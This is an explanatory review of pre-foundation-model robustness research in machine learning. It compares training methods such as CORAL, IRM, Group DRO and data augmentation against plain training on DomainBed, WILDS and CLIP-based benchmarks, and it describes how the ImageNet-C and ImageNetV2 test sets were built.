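# The Lasting Value of Robustness Benchmarks After Robustness Training Methods Fell Out of Use

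## Robustness research before foundation models, and the claim about its legacy

Robustness research in machine learning is the study of how to build models that keep working when their inputs differ from their training data. The field was busy from about 2016 to 2021, when researchers worked mainly on image classifiers and, to a lesser extent, text classifiers. They developed training methods for robustness, collections of test images, and rules for comparing models. Then models trained on huge amounts of web data, without special measures for robustness, did better on the field's tests than models trained with its own methods. Some have concluded that the tests and measurement practices were the part of the work that mattered.

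The central concept is distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. Data from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution, and data from a different source are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories with about 1.2 million for training, was the standard dataset for building and comparing image classifiers for roughly a decade. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a set of about fifty black-and-white sketches for each of those categories. AlexNet, a famous early network, recognises more than half of ImageNet's ordinary test photographs, but it recognised only 12% of the sketches. It mistook a stethoscope for a hook and, with 74% confidence, an Afghan hound for a mop.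 Wang and colleagues suspected that the network had matched a curve in the first case and a patch of fur in the second, and had made little use of the object's overall shape.

The same paper proposed a remedy. During training, a small auxiliary classifier predicts the label from each small patch of the image, and the main network incurs a penalty when the patches alone are enough to identify the object. This pushes the network towards evidence that only the whole image contains. Five extra rounds of training with the penalty raised AlexNet's accuracy on the sketches from 12.0% to 13.1%. The retrained network correctly classified 1,617 sketches that the original had missed, but misclassified 1,098 that the original had got right. A year later, *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) reported a larger gain, from 10.3% to 18.1%, for an AlexNet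 trained with randomly filtered images.

### Why safety researchers took an interest

For a safety researcher, the low score matters less than the errors on the hound and the mop, where the network's output gave no hint that it was wrong. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described five research problems about accidents in machine learning, including robustness to distributional shift. Their running example was a cleaning robot. Harsh materials that worked well on factory floors could damage an office, and a robot that had never seen a pet might try to wash one with soap. They were particularly concerned about silent failures. A medical classifier can return a wrong diagnosis with such confidence that nobody sends the case to a human for review. A safety check that relies on a trained model, such as a vision system that judges whether a route is clear,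 can fail in the same way.

Formally, a model is trained on a distribution $p_0$ and then used on a possibly different distribution $p^*$, for which few or no labelled examples exist. The model should often perform well on $p^*$, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or request human input.

Statisticians had a partial answer for cases where only the mix of inputs changes and the right label for any given input stays the same, so that $p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x)$. Under this assumption, called covariate shift, one can weight each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$ and estimate from the labelled training data how the model will do on $p^*$. The assumption looks reasonable for the sketches, since a drawing of a stethoscope still deserves the label "stethoscope". But images that resemble line drawings are so rare in ImageNet that those few would get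 very large weights, and the estimate would depend heavily on each of them. Amodei and colleagues noted that the estimate's variance can even be infinite when the two distributions are far apart, and that the covariate shift assumption is untestable.

They also mentioned cruder measures. One was to train on several distributions at once and hope the model also works on a new one, the idea behind an older line of work called domain generalization. Another was to stress-test models on data sufficiently unlike the training data, which is roughly what ImageNet-Sketch was later for.

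Five years later, in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) put robustness first among four problems, ahead of monitoring, alignment and what they called systemic safety. Their co-authors included John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who had also co-written the 2016 paper. The emphasis had moved to rare and extreme events. A stop sign, for example, is harder to recognise when it is tilted, half hidden, printed on a shirt, or held upside down by a traffic officer. Hendrycks and colleagues asked for new benchmarks (standard tests on which researchers compare models) before they suggested anything about training, and they wanted "wild" shifts that cause large drops in accuracy. They doubted that existing massive datasets would suffice, because driving systems with petabytes of data still failed on unusual roads. In a later co-written post for the series *Pragmatic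 AI Safety*, Hendrycks explained that they had written little about existential risk in the paper because it would have put off many academic readers.

Plenty of robustness work had more ordinary motives. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) opens with self-driving cars in bad weather and medical systems that fail at a new hospital. Robustness research was therefore only partly a safety project, though the safety agendas drew on it and recommended more of it.

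### Four kinds of output

The line produced training methods, test sets, measurement habits and empirical findings. Any argument about its legacy goes wrong quickly if these run together.

A training method in this field is a robustness intervention, that is, a change to training or architecture meant to raise accuracy under distribution shift. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists the main families from before the foundation-model era:

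- data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples;
- adversarial training, which adds inputs that someone has modified to mislead the model;
- label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence;
- invariant learning, which looks for features that stay stable from one environment to another;
- ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models.

Domain generalization overlaps with these. Its algorithms learn from several known data sources so that the model will work on an unseen one.

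*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) divides shifts into natural ones, where the test images are unmodified, and synthetic ones, where someone has altered existing images to test robustness. By this definition, a sketch counts as a natural shift and a photograph with computer-generated fog counts as a synthetic one. Besides ImageNet-Sketch, the natural test sets include ImageNetV2 (new photographs, collected by much the same procedure as the originals), ImageNet-A (photographs that a standard network had misclassified) and ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions). The best-known synthetic set is ImageNet-C, which consists of photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and compression damage.

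A measurement habit is a rule for testing models that does not depend on a particular dataset. Taori and colleagues urged researchers to account for a model's accuracy on ordinary images before calling it robust, since a generally better model will also do better on hard images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that researchers who propose a domain generalization algorithm must also specify how to choose its settings, because otherwise people may tune it, knowingly or not, on the test data. Neither rule is specific to ImageNet, and researchers could apply both to kinds of models that did not yet exist.

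Empirical findings are claims about how models behave. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts seldom carried over to natural ones. That finding remains true of the models they tested, but it may not hold for later models.

A single paper often makes several kinds of contribution. Wang and colleagues supplied a training method, a test set and some evidence about local patterns. Taori and colleagues said they did not intend to introduce a method or a dataset, and they mainly contributed a research habit and a set of findings.

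### The move to web-scale pretraining

Meanwhile, the way people built models changed. A vision researcher in 2018 typically trained on one curated dataset with human labels. Language models were the first to move away from this approach. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems explains that predicting the next token of a text requires no human annotation, so companies could train on almost anything they found online. Vision models followed, using captions in place of labels. The results are foundation models, which learn first from very large and broad data and are then used for many tasks. "Paradigm change" here means this move from one curated dataset to web-scale pretraining, not the larger kind of change Thomas Kuhn described. In robustness, the change came with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million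 captioned web images. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%, as measured on the older test sets, including ImageNet-Sketch.

### The claim in three strengths

The strongest version of the claim is that the training methods added nothing. Schmidt comes closest to this in the lecture slides *Empirical science of ML*: "No current robustness technique achieves non-trivial effective robustness." Effective robustness is accuracy under shift beyond what a model's standard accuracy predicts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding is nearly as strong. Carefully implemented empirical risk minimization (ERM), plain training that minimises average error on the pooled data, did at least as well as specialised domain generalization algorithms.

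Neither source supports the claim of "nothing". Schmidt's sentence accompanies results on ImageNetV2, and on a later slide, about sketches and renditions, Schmidt concedes some gains from adversarial training and data augmentation. Taori and colleagues, including Schmidt, measured an effective robustness of 11.2 percentage points on ImageNet-R for a combination of two augmentation methods. The plain training that did so well for Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also included data augmentation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, think that adjusting the model cannot solve the problem for foundation models, but they still call many of the older techniques useful as components of a larger system.

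A more moderate form of the claim is that the methods mattered less than the evaluations. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* supports this by arguing that metrics drive the field, so anyone who wants to influence the field must define them. That is advice about how to have influence, however, not an assessment of the years 2016 to 2021. Hardt makes the related point that a benchmark's main scientific contribution is its ranking of models, because the scores themselves do not carry over even to a similar dataset. On this view, a test set can have lasting value even if its scores soon become outdated.

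Saying that the methods "mattered less" than the evaluations requires a common scale, and the two depended on each other. Without the test sets, nobody could have said how much more robust the web-trained models were. But Taori and colleagues needed models with explicit robustness interventions, 86 of which were in their testbed, to find that such interventions rarely helped on natural shifts.

The most cautious form of the claim is that the evaluations aged better than the methods. This could be true even if the methods were valuable in their day, or if the evaluations aged badly but the methods aged worse. There is some evidence that the evaluations have aged badly. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, point out that web-scale training data contain many sketches and paintings, so sketches are no longer an unfamiliar style for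 models trained on that data. *LAION-C*, a benchmark paper, makes the same point about ImageNet-C, since blur and compression damage are common on the web.

None of these authors defends the whole claim, which is pieced together from several sources, most of them written for other purposes. Some safety researchers do hold the general thesis that a change of paradigm makes algorithms obsolete but leaves datasets useful, but they apply it to AI research as a whole. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* raises a more radical doubt, which applies to evaluations as well as methods. It would leave any safety problems that scale solves to capabilities researchers.

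### Three tests of survival

"Outlasting" a paradigm change can mean at least three things, and each calls for its own test.

The first test is whether researchers still use the output. ImageNet-Sketch passes easily. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP* (2026), a study of methods that adjust a deployed model, evaluates on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Use is easy to check, but it proves little on its own. Researchers keep running an old benchmark because it is free and quick, and because earlier papers reported scores on it.

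The test of validity is therefore whether the output still serves its purpose. If a test set measures generalization to unfamiliar data, that data must still be unfamiliar. Adding a training method to a current model must still raise accuracy under shift by more than plain training would. A measurement habit stays valid as long as it prevents the mistake that prompted it, and a finding stays valid as long as it holds for models built later. ImageNet-Sketch may pass the test of use but fail this one, at least for models trained on many drawings.

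The remaining test is influence, meaning whether the output changed what anyone concluded or did. An output can pass this test even if it is now obsolete. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) used the older natural-shift test sets to compare models trained with and without captions on the same images. The captions made almost no difference to robustness, which pointed to the training data as the source of CLIP's advantage. The test sets therefore helped to settle a question that their makers had not posed. Influence is the hardest of the three tests to establish, because it requires guessing what people would have concluded without the output. Citations and recommendations in research agendas do not show influence. Better evidence is a decision or conclusion that would have been different if a particular measurement had come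 out differently.

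## Training methods for robustness and how they compared with plain training

Every training method for robustness starts from a guess about what will stay the same when the data change. Plain training makes such a guess too. Under ERM, the researcher pools all the training data and looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss,

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

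where $\ell$ measures how far the model's prediction for the input $x_i$ is from the correct label $y_i$. This works well if future data come from the same source as the training data. If they don't, the researcher has to supply some further information or assumption, and the main families of methods differ mostly in what they ask for.

### Feature alignment: CORAL and DANN

An image classifier has two parts. One turns the image into a list of numbers, called its features, and the other reads the label off those features. Alignment methods work on the features. They assume that the training data come from several domains, for instance photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects, and they add a penalty to the ERM objective when the features of different domains have different distributions:

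$$\text{average loss} \;+\; \lambda \times \text{difference between domains}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ is a hyperparameter, a setting that the researcher picks before training starts.

CORAL (correlation alignment) compares the means and covariances of the features in each domain. DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) trains a second network to predict from the features which domain an image came from, while the main network learns features that prevent that prediction. If the method works, the features contain no information about whether an image was a sketch or a photograph.

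Both methods need a domain label on every training image. Their inventors designed them for domain adaptation, an easier problem in which the researcher also has unlabelled images from the domain where the model will be used. In domain generalization the researcher has no such images, so the methods can only align the training domains with each other, and there is no guarantee that the unseen domain will align with them too.

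The theoretical case for alignment comes from a classical result that bounds a classifier's error on a new domain by its error on the training domains plus a measure of how far apart the domains are. Alignment looks like a way to reduce that distance. But *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, 2021) found that this theory did not tightly explain how plainly trained networks perform under shift.

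Alignment can also do harm. Suppose one wildlife camera photographs mostly coyotes and another mostly bobcats. Features that separate the two animals should then have different distributions at the two cameras, but the penalty discourages the model from learning them. A variant called C-DANN is designed to avoid this by aligning features only within each class.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) imposes a weaker requirement than matching feature distributions across domains. It requires only that the best linear classifier on top of the features be the same in every domain.

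Colored MNIST, a dataset from the paper that introduced IRM, illustrates the idea. Its images are handwritten digits in artificial colours, and the relation between colour and label changes from domain to domain. A classifier that relied on colour would need different weights in each domain, so IRM penalises features that carry colour. The digit's shape predicts the label in much the same way in every domain, so IRM allows features that carry shape.

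Like CORAL and DANN, IRM needs domain labels. It also needs training domains in which the relationship between the misleading cue and the label differs. If colour predicted the label equally well in all of them, the penalty would not reduce the network's reliance on colour.

### Group DRO

The average that ERM minimises can hide a great deal. Suppose 95% of the examples belong to one group, on which a model is 97% accurate, and 5% belong to another, on which it is 60% accurate. Its average accuracy is

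$$0.95 \times 97 + 0.05 \times 60 = 95.15\%,$$

while its worst-group accuracy is 60%. Now take a second model that gets 93% on the large group and 88% on the small one. Its average is 92.75%. Judged by averages, the first model is better, because a point gained on the large group counts nineteen times as much as a point gained on the small one. Anyone in the small group would want the second model.

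Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, builds the second preference into training. It minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat{P}_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

where $\hat{P}_g$ is the training data of group $g$. The algorithm of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, keeps a weight for each group. High losses push a group's weight up, and the size of each training step depends on the weight of the group that the example came from. Groups on which the model does badly therefore gain influence over it.

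The method needs a group label for every training example, but not for the examples the model is later applied to. It assumes that future data will be a mixture of the groups in the training data, with only their proportions changed. This is a narrower goal than handling an unseen domain.

Sagawa and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by placing cut-out birds on backgrounds of land or water. Most of the waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A plainly trained network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group, close to the invented figures above.

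Group DRO alone did not reliably improve accuracy on the worst group. A large network can fit every training image perfectly, which leaves the training loss close to zero in every group and gives Group DRO almost nothing to reduce. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which the task is to recognise hair colour and blond men are rare, plain training and Group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues addressed this with much stronger regularization, which keeps the network from fitting the training data exactly. They either penalized large parameter values heavily or stopped training early. With the heavy penalty, Group DRO reached 86.7% on CelebA's worst group, compared with 37.8% for plain training.

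They then tuned each method over the same range of penalties and stopping times. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ERM and 91.4% for Group DRO, though Group DRO's average accuracy was 3.5 points lower than ERM's. A cruder method, which draws examples from every group equally often, reached 88.0% on the worst group. On MultiNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, the cruder method did worse than ERM, scoring 64.8% on the worst group compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for Group DRO.

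### Data augmentation: AugMix and DeepAugment

Augmentation changes the training examples but keeps the ERM objective. AugMix, for example, applies random chains of simple image operations, such as shifting the picture or reducing the number of colour levels.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which sends each training image through a neural network that outputs another image. The paper used two such networks, one built for image compression and one for sharpening low-resolution pictures. As the image passes through, the method randomly alters the network, for example by zeroing or negating some of its weights. The output is a distorted picture in which a person can still recognise the object. The classifier trains on the clean and distorted images together. A version with random, untrained image networks also produced useful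 distortions.

Neither method needs domain or group labels, which makes augmentation much easier to apply than the other three families. It does assume that the chosen distortions leave the label intact and disturb the same cues that the real shift will disturb. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz described augmentation as a kind of feature removal, in which a network trained on dogs with many altered textures learns to rely less on texture. This helps if the real shift changes texture, but there is no particular reason for it to help otherwise.

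### DomainBed

By 2020 the literature on domain generalization contained dozens of algorithms and no fair way to compare them. Researchers used different networks and datasets, and many did not say how they had chosen their hyperparameters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testing framework, DomainBed, and used it to test fourteen algorithms under the same procedure on seven image datasets. Each domain served in turn as the unseen test domain. For every algorithm and test domain, they tried twenty random hyperparameter settings, and they repeated the study three times, training 58,000 models in total. Except on the two datasets of digits, every model started from a ResNet-50, a standard image network, already trained on ImageNet.

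Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared three ways of choosing among the twenty settings. The first uses held-out images from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and tests the model on it. The third uses images from the test domain itself. This is strictly speaking cheating, and they included it only to see how much a better choice of settings could achieve.

| Average accuracy (%) | Chosen on training domains | Chosen by leaving a domain out | Chosen on the test domain |
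|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |
| CORAL | 67.5 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| DANN | 66.1 | 63.4 | 67.7 |
| IRM | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |
| Group DRO | 64.8 | 62.7 | 67.9 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no algorithm beat plain training (ERM) by more than one point under the same conditions, although CORAL leads by 1.8 points in the middle column of their results. They also reported that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant, and they advised practitioners to use either ERM or CORAL. The finding is therefore slightly weaker than the slogan that nothing beats plain training.

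The near-tie arises partly because most of these algorithms behave like ERM under some settings, such as when $\lambda$ is zero, so a thorough search will seldom leave them far behind. The search also found no settings that put them far ahead of ERM, although it could have.

IRM's advantage over ERM on Colored MNIST depended on how the settings were chosen. With settings chosen on the training domains, IRM scored 52.0% and ERM 51.5%. With settings chosen on the test domain, IRM scored 67.7% and ERM 57.8%. IRM therefore had a real advantage on the dataset that illustrates its assumption, but a researcher without test data could not find the settings that produced it. That advantage is of very little use to someone who has to deploy a model, but of some use to someone who wants to know whether the underlying idea is sound.

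Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 improved ERM's accuracy by almost four points, several times CORAL's lead in the first column. Augmentation added about half a point, though the pretrained networks had already benefited from augmentation during their ImageNet training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that the accuracy of an ImageNet-pretrained network on an unseen domain depends mainly on its accuracy on ImageNet.

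They cautioned that a broad negative claim about an algorithm cannot be proved, because it always depends on a particular experimental setting. They also questioned some of the datasets, arguing that anyone who needed to classify cartoons would collect a few labelled ones. Yu and colleagues (2024) later argued in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that the protocol can leak information about the test data, and they recommended training from scratch or starting from a network pretrained without labels.

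### WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets that are more realistic than cartoons and coloured digits. They include tumour slides from different hospitals, photographs from different wildlife cameras, satellite images from different years and regions, and online comments that mention different demographic groups. Koh and colleagues ran ERM, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO on them and chose settings using a separate validation set that was itself shifted from the training data.

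Plain training (ERM) had the best score on eight of the ten datasets. On the wildlife cameras, CORAL scored slightly higher than ERM, with 32.8 against 31.0 on a measure that averages over species, while IRM scored 15.1. On the hospital slides, ERM reached 70.3%, Group DRO 68.4%, IRM 64.2% and CORAL 59.5%, but this ranking is unreliable because the figures varied by six to eight points between repeated runs.

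On the satellite images, ERM scored 32.3% in its worst region, while the same kind of model scored 48.6% when its training data included some images from the test distribution. A better method could in principle have recovered some of that sixteen-point difference, but the three specialised algorithms scored between 30.0% and 31.7%, all below ERM.

Group DRO clearly beat ERM on one dataset, CivilComments, which tests whether a model can recognise toxic comments. Its accuracy on the worst demographic group was 70.0%, against 56.0% for ERM. CivilComments was also the only dataset where just the group proportions changed between training and testing, which is the problem Group DRO was designed for. CORAL and IRM also did well, at 65.6% and 66.3%, but Koh and colleagues traced those gains to a detail of their implementation that gave the model more examples from minority groups.

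Koh and colleagues still thought training methods were worth pursuing despite these results. They pointed out that CORAL and Group DRO were developed for other problem settings, and that their own datasets had many more domains than earlier ones, which future algorithms might exploit.

### Where augmentation helped, and where it did not

*The Many Faces of Robustness* covers elaborate data augmentation, which DomainBed and WILDS barely address. Its findings are the best evidence against the view that robustness methods never worked on natural distribution shifts.

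Hendrycks and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 that misclassified 63.9% of ImageNet-R, the set of renditions. AugMix reduced the error to 58.9%, DeepAugment to 57.8%, and the two together to 53.2%. With both, the error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes barely changed, from 7.9% to 8.0%, so the gain on ImageNet-R does not come from a generally better classifier. A much larger network, ResNet-152, had an ImageNet-R error of 58.7%. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled photographs reduced the error only to 62.8%.

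Adversarial training narrowed the gap in error between ordinary photographs and renditions, but only because it tripled the error on ordinary photographs. It also did worse than plain training on renditions.

The methods that helped with the artificial corruptions of ImageNet-C also helped with real blur, which Hendrycks and colleagues tested using 1,000 blurry photographs they collected from the web. This goes against Taori and colleagues' finding that robustness to synthetic shifts seldom carries over to natural ones, at least when the natural shift closely resembles a synthetic one.

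To test the effect of geography, the researchers trained classifiers to recognise types of business from Google Street View pictures of storefronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. On new pictures from those countries, the plain model's error was 27.2%. Its error changed little on pictures from an older camera or an earlier year, but rose to 56.7% on pictures from France. Augmentation made little difference there, with errors of 55.4% for AugMix and 59.1% for DeepAugment. French shops differ from American ones in architecture and design, and training on distorted textures doesn't teach a network those differences.

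Another test used photographs of clothing and varied the garment's size, the camera angle, the zoom and how much of the garment was hidden. Augmentation raised scores slightly under these shifts, but by about as much on unshifted images.

Augmentation helped when the shift changed texture and fine image detail, which the distortions also change, but it did little for changes in place or viewpoint. This fits the assumption behind augmentation. Hendrycks and colleagues found no method that helped with every shift, and asked researchers to test on several shifts at once.

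### Adding the methods to CLIP

All of these experiments either predate CLIP or do not use it. When researchers began training from CLIP instead of a network pretrained on ImageNet, scores on the DomainBed datasets rose sharply, and it became hard to tell whether the training methods had improved or only the pretrained model had.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) found a way to separate the two. CLIP represents images and texts as lists of numbers, called embeddings, and its training makes the embedding of an image more similar to that of its caption. Before any further training, Teterwak and colleagues compared the embedding of every image in five DomainBed datasets with that of its correct label, written as a short caption such as "a photo of a dog". A high similarity score means that the pretrained model had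 already connected the image with the correct label.

They removed images with very low scores, many of which were mislabeled, and images with very high scores, which often had the answer written in the picture. They then split the rest at a score of 0.21. Images below that score form a new test set, DomainBed-OOP ("out of pretraining"). All methods started from the same open reproduction of CLIP and trained on the full datasets.

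| Average accuracy (%) | Well matched | Badly matched (DomainBed-OOP) | Original datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no further training | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| MIRO with MPA (both 2022) | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| CLIPood (2023) | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Training that includes the test domain | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

Every method does far worse on the badly matched images. This is partly because the split selects images that the pretrained model had trouble with. But a model that has seen the test domain (bottom row) reaches 75.8% on the same images, so they are learnable, and the best method still falls almost nineteen points short. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly use what the model learned in pretraining and learn little new from the training domains.

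Their other main finding, that recent methods do not beat older ones on the hard images, needs qualification. CLIPood is level with a combination of two older methods, MIRO and MPA, but about four points ahead of either one alone. MIRO keeps the network's features close to those it started with, and MPA averages its parameters over the course of training. Both are only a year older than CLIPood and date from after CLIP's release. CORAL, the one robustness method in the table from before CLIP, scored below ERM on both halves of the split.

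ERM also does badly, ending up below the CLIP model it started from. Its 65.5% is only about two points above what Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ResNet-50 averaged on the same five datasets. Apparently, training the whole network on a few small domains overwrote much of what it had learned from the web. Teterwak and colleagues used the settings recommended by each method's authors and did not repeat DomainBed's long search, so better tuning might have improved some of these results. Still, training methods in 2019 were supposed to extract something general from the training domains, whereas the methods that worked by 2023 were largely those that preserved what the pretrained network already knew.

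Later work by Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) supports this. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, they trained CLIP further on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets, where DANN did worse than plain fine-tuning. In one version, they first made CLIP partly forget a range of image styles so that the test data would be less familiar. The average score was then 45.5% with no further training, 43.6% after plain fine-tuning and 42.5% with DANN. They attribute DANN's result to the way it forces the whole network to discard information about style, which also removes much of CLIP's useful knowledge.

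Son and colleagues still sought invariance, but their method lets the network keep its knowledge of styles and requires only the final classification step to ignore it. The method scored 48.6% in the same test. It also trains on several thousand generated images in different styles, but they report that DANN failed to improve CLIP even with such images. The idea behind alignment may therefore have had some value.

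According to the survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025), newer methods rely more on CLIP's link between images and words than on explicit alignment of domains. The survey also reports that two of the standard datasets, PACS and VLCS, are close to saturation, the point at which the best models all score too high to tell apart. Researchers still use them. *SHED* (2026), a method for adapting CLIP, reports results on the original, unsplit versions of the same five datasets, so its average gain of 9.2% over unadapted CLIP mixes images that CLIP already classified well with images that it did not.

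### In what sense the methods are obsolete

A method may be called obsolete because another now works better, because adding it no longer helps, or because it never helped much. The reason is not the same for all four families.

Feature alignment and IRM had almost no advantage over well-tuned plain training, at least on natural images from unseen domains. Tuned plain training matched them in DomainBed and usually beat them in WILDS. CORAL's small lead in DomainBed is the best counterexample, but it disappeared when Teterwak and colleagues tried CORAL on CLIP. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released the first DomainBed results in July 2020, and Koh and colleagues released the first WILDS results that December, both before CLIP came out. These methods had already failed to beat a well-tuned baseline, so web-scale pretraining did not make them obsolete, and they are poor evidence of what a change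 of paradigm does to good methods.

Augmentation made networks more robust to renditions and corruptions, but pretraining later worked far better. The best augmented ResNet-50 still misclassified 53.2% of ImageNet-R. In the same paper, a larger network pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures misclassified 24.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that Instagram is full of drawings and other artwork, so ImageNet-R may not have been much of a shift for that network.

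Two years later, *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) made a broader comparison, searching more than two hundred image classifiers for ones that were at least 75% accurate on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy under natural shifts. Only CLIP and two similar models, ALIGN and BASIC, qualified, and all three were trained on at least 400 million images with text. Under artificial shifts such as noise and blur, no model that Feuer and colleagues could test met the standard, and the largest CLIP model kept only 67.6% of its accuracy. Pretraining had therefore overtaken augmentation more clearly on renditions and other natural shifts than on the corruptions for which much augmentation was designed. None of these comparisons added AugMix or DeepAugment to a web-trained model, so they don't show whether pretraining makes augmentation unnecessary.

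Group DRO is the least obsolete of these methods. On the problem it was designed for, it beat plain training by wide margins, including in two experiments on models already pretrained on large amounts of text. The MultiNLI experiment used BERT, and the one on toxic comments used a smaller version of it. Even after that pretraining, plainly trained models performed worse on rare groups than on common ones. Group DRO was never much use on unseen domains, though, and its need for group labels limits where it can be applied.

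## How the robustness test sets were built

To test a model under distribution shift, a researcher needs different images whose correct labels are still known. Researchers built each ImageNet test set in one of four ways: altering existing photographs, repeating ImageNet's original collection process, gathering new pictures to a specification, or keeping only pictures that a model got wrong. WILDS instead uses data from settings where people might deploy a classifier. Each procedure affects what the scores mean.

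### Altering existing images: ImageNet-C

The cheapest way to get a shifted image with a known label is to damage one that already has a label. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, started from ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, on which most researchers test their models. They wrote algorithms for fifteen kinds of corruption in four groups:

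- noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse noise);
- blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom);
- weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness);
- digital effects (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression).

Each corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 versions of every photograph and 3.75 million images in total. Where possible, the algorithms vary the corruption from image to image, so no two images have the same fog.

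Nobody had to label the corrupted images, because adding fog to a photo of a frog doesn't change the correct label. This reasoning is weakest at the highest severity levels, where some objects may be hard for anyone to recognise. Hendrycks and Dietterich described the corruptions as ranging from negligible to "pulverizing".

Some corruptions do more harm than others at the same nominal severity. Fog, for instance, hides objects more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided a model's errors by those of AlexNet. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

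$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the fifteen corruptions,

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}^f_c,$$

usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, which means that it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it misclassified 76.7% of the images. A model can also score above 100. SqueezeNet, a network about as accurate as AlexNet on clean photographs, scored 104.4.

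A low mCE may just reflect higher accuracy on clean photographs, of which ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9% and AlexNet 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also computed a relative mCE, which counts only the errors that corruption adds. ResNet-50 scored 105.0 on that measure, so corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's. They concluded that years of better architectures had barely changed robustness itself. They reported their main results as these ratios rather than as plain drops in accuracy.

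The test corruptions are meant to be new to the model, but anyone can download the code and train on them. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged this and asked researchers who did it to say so. They also supplied four extra corruptions for tuning. Other researchers have not always used the original scoring. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that slightly different versions of the procedure were already in use, and *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) reports plain average accuracy over nineteen corruptions. "ImageNet-C" scores from two papers may therefore not be comparable.

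### Repeating the collection: ImageNetV2

By 2019 researchers had been tuning models on the same ImageNet test photographs for almost a decade, and the models might have come to fit those particular photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could.

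Recht and colleagues searched the photo site Flickr for images uploaded in about the same period as the originals. They then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers saw grids of 48 images, each with the definition of a class, and selected the images that showed that class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also included images from the original test set, so the researchers could estimate selection frequencies for those too. For each class, they picked ten new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals. Finally, they checked the set by hand to remove wrong labels, which left 10,000 images.

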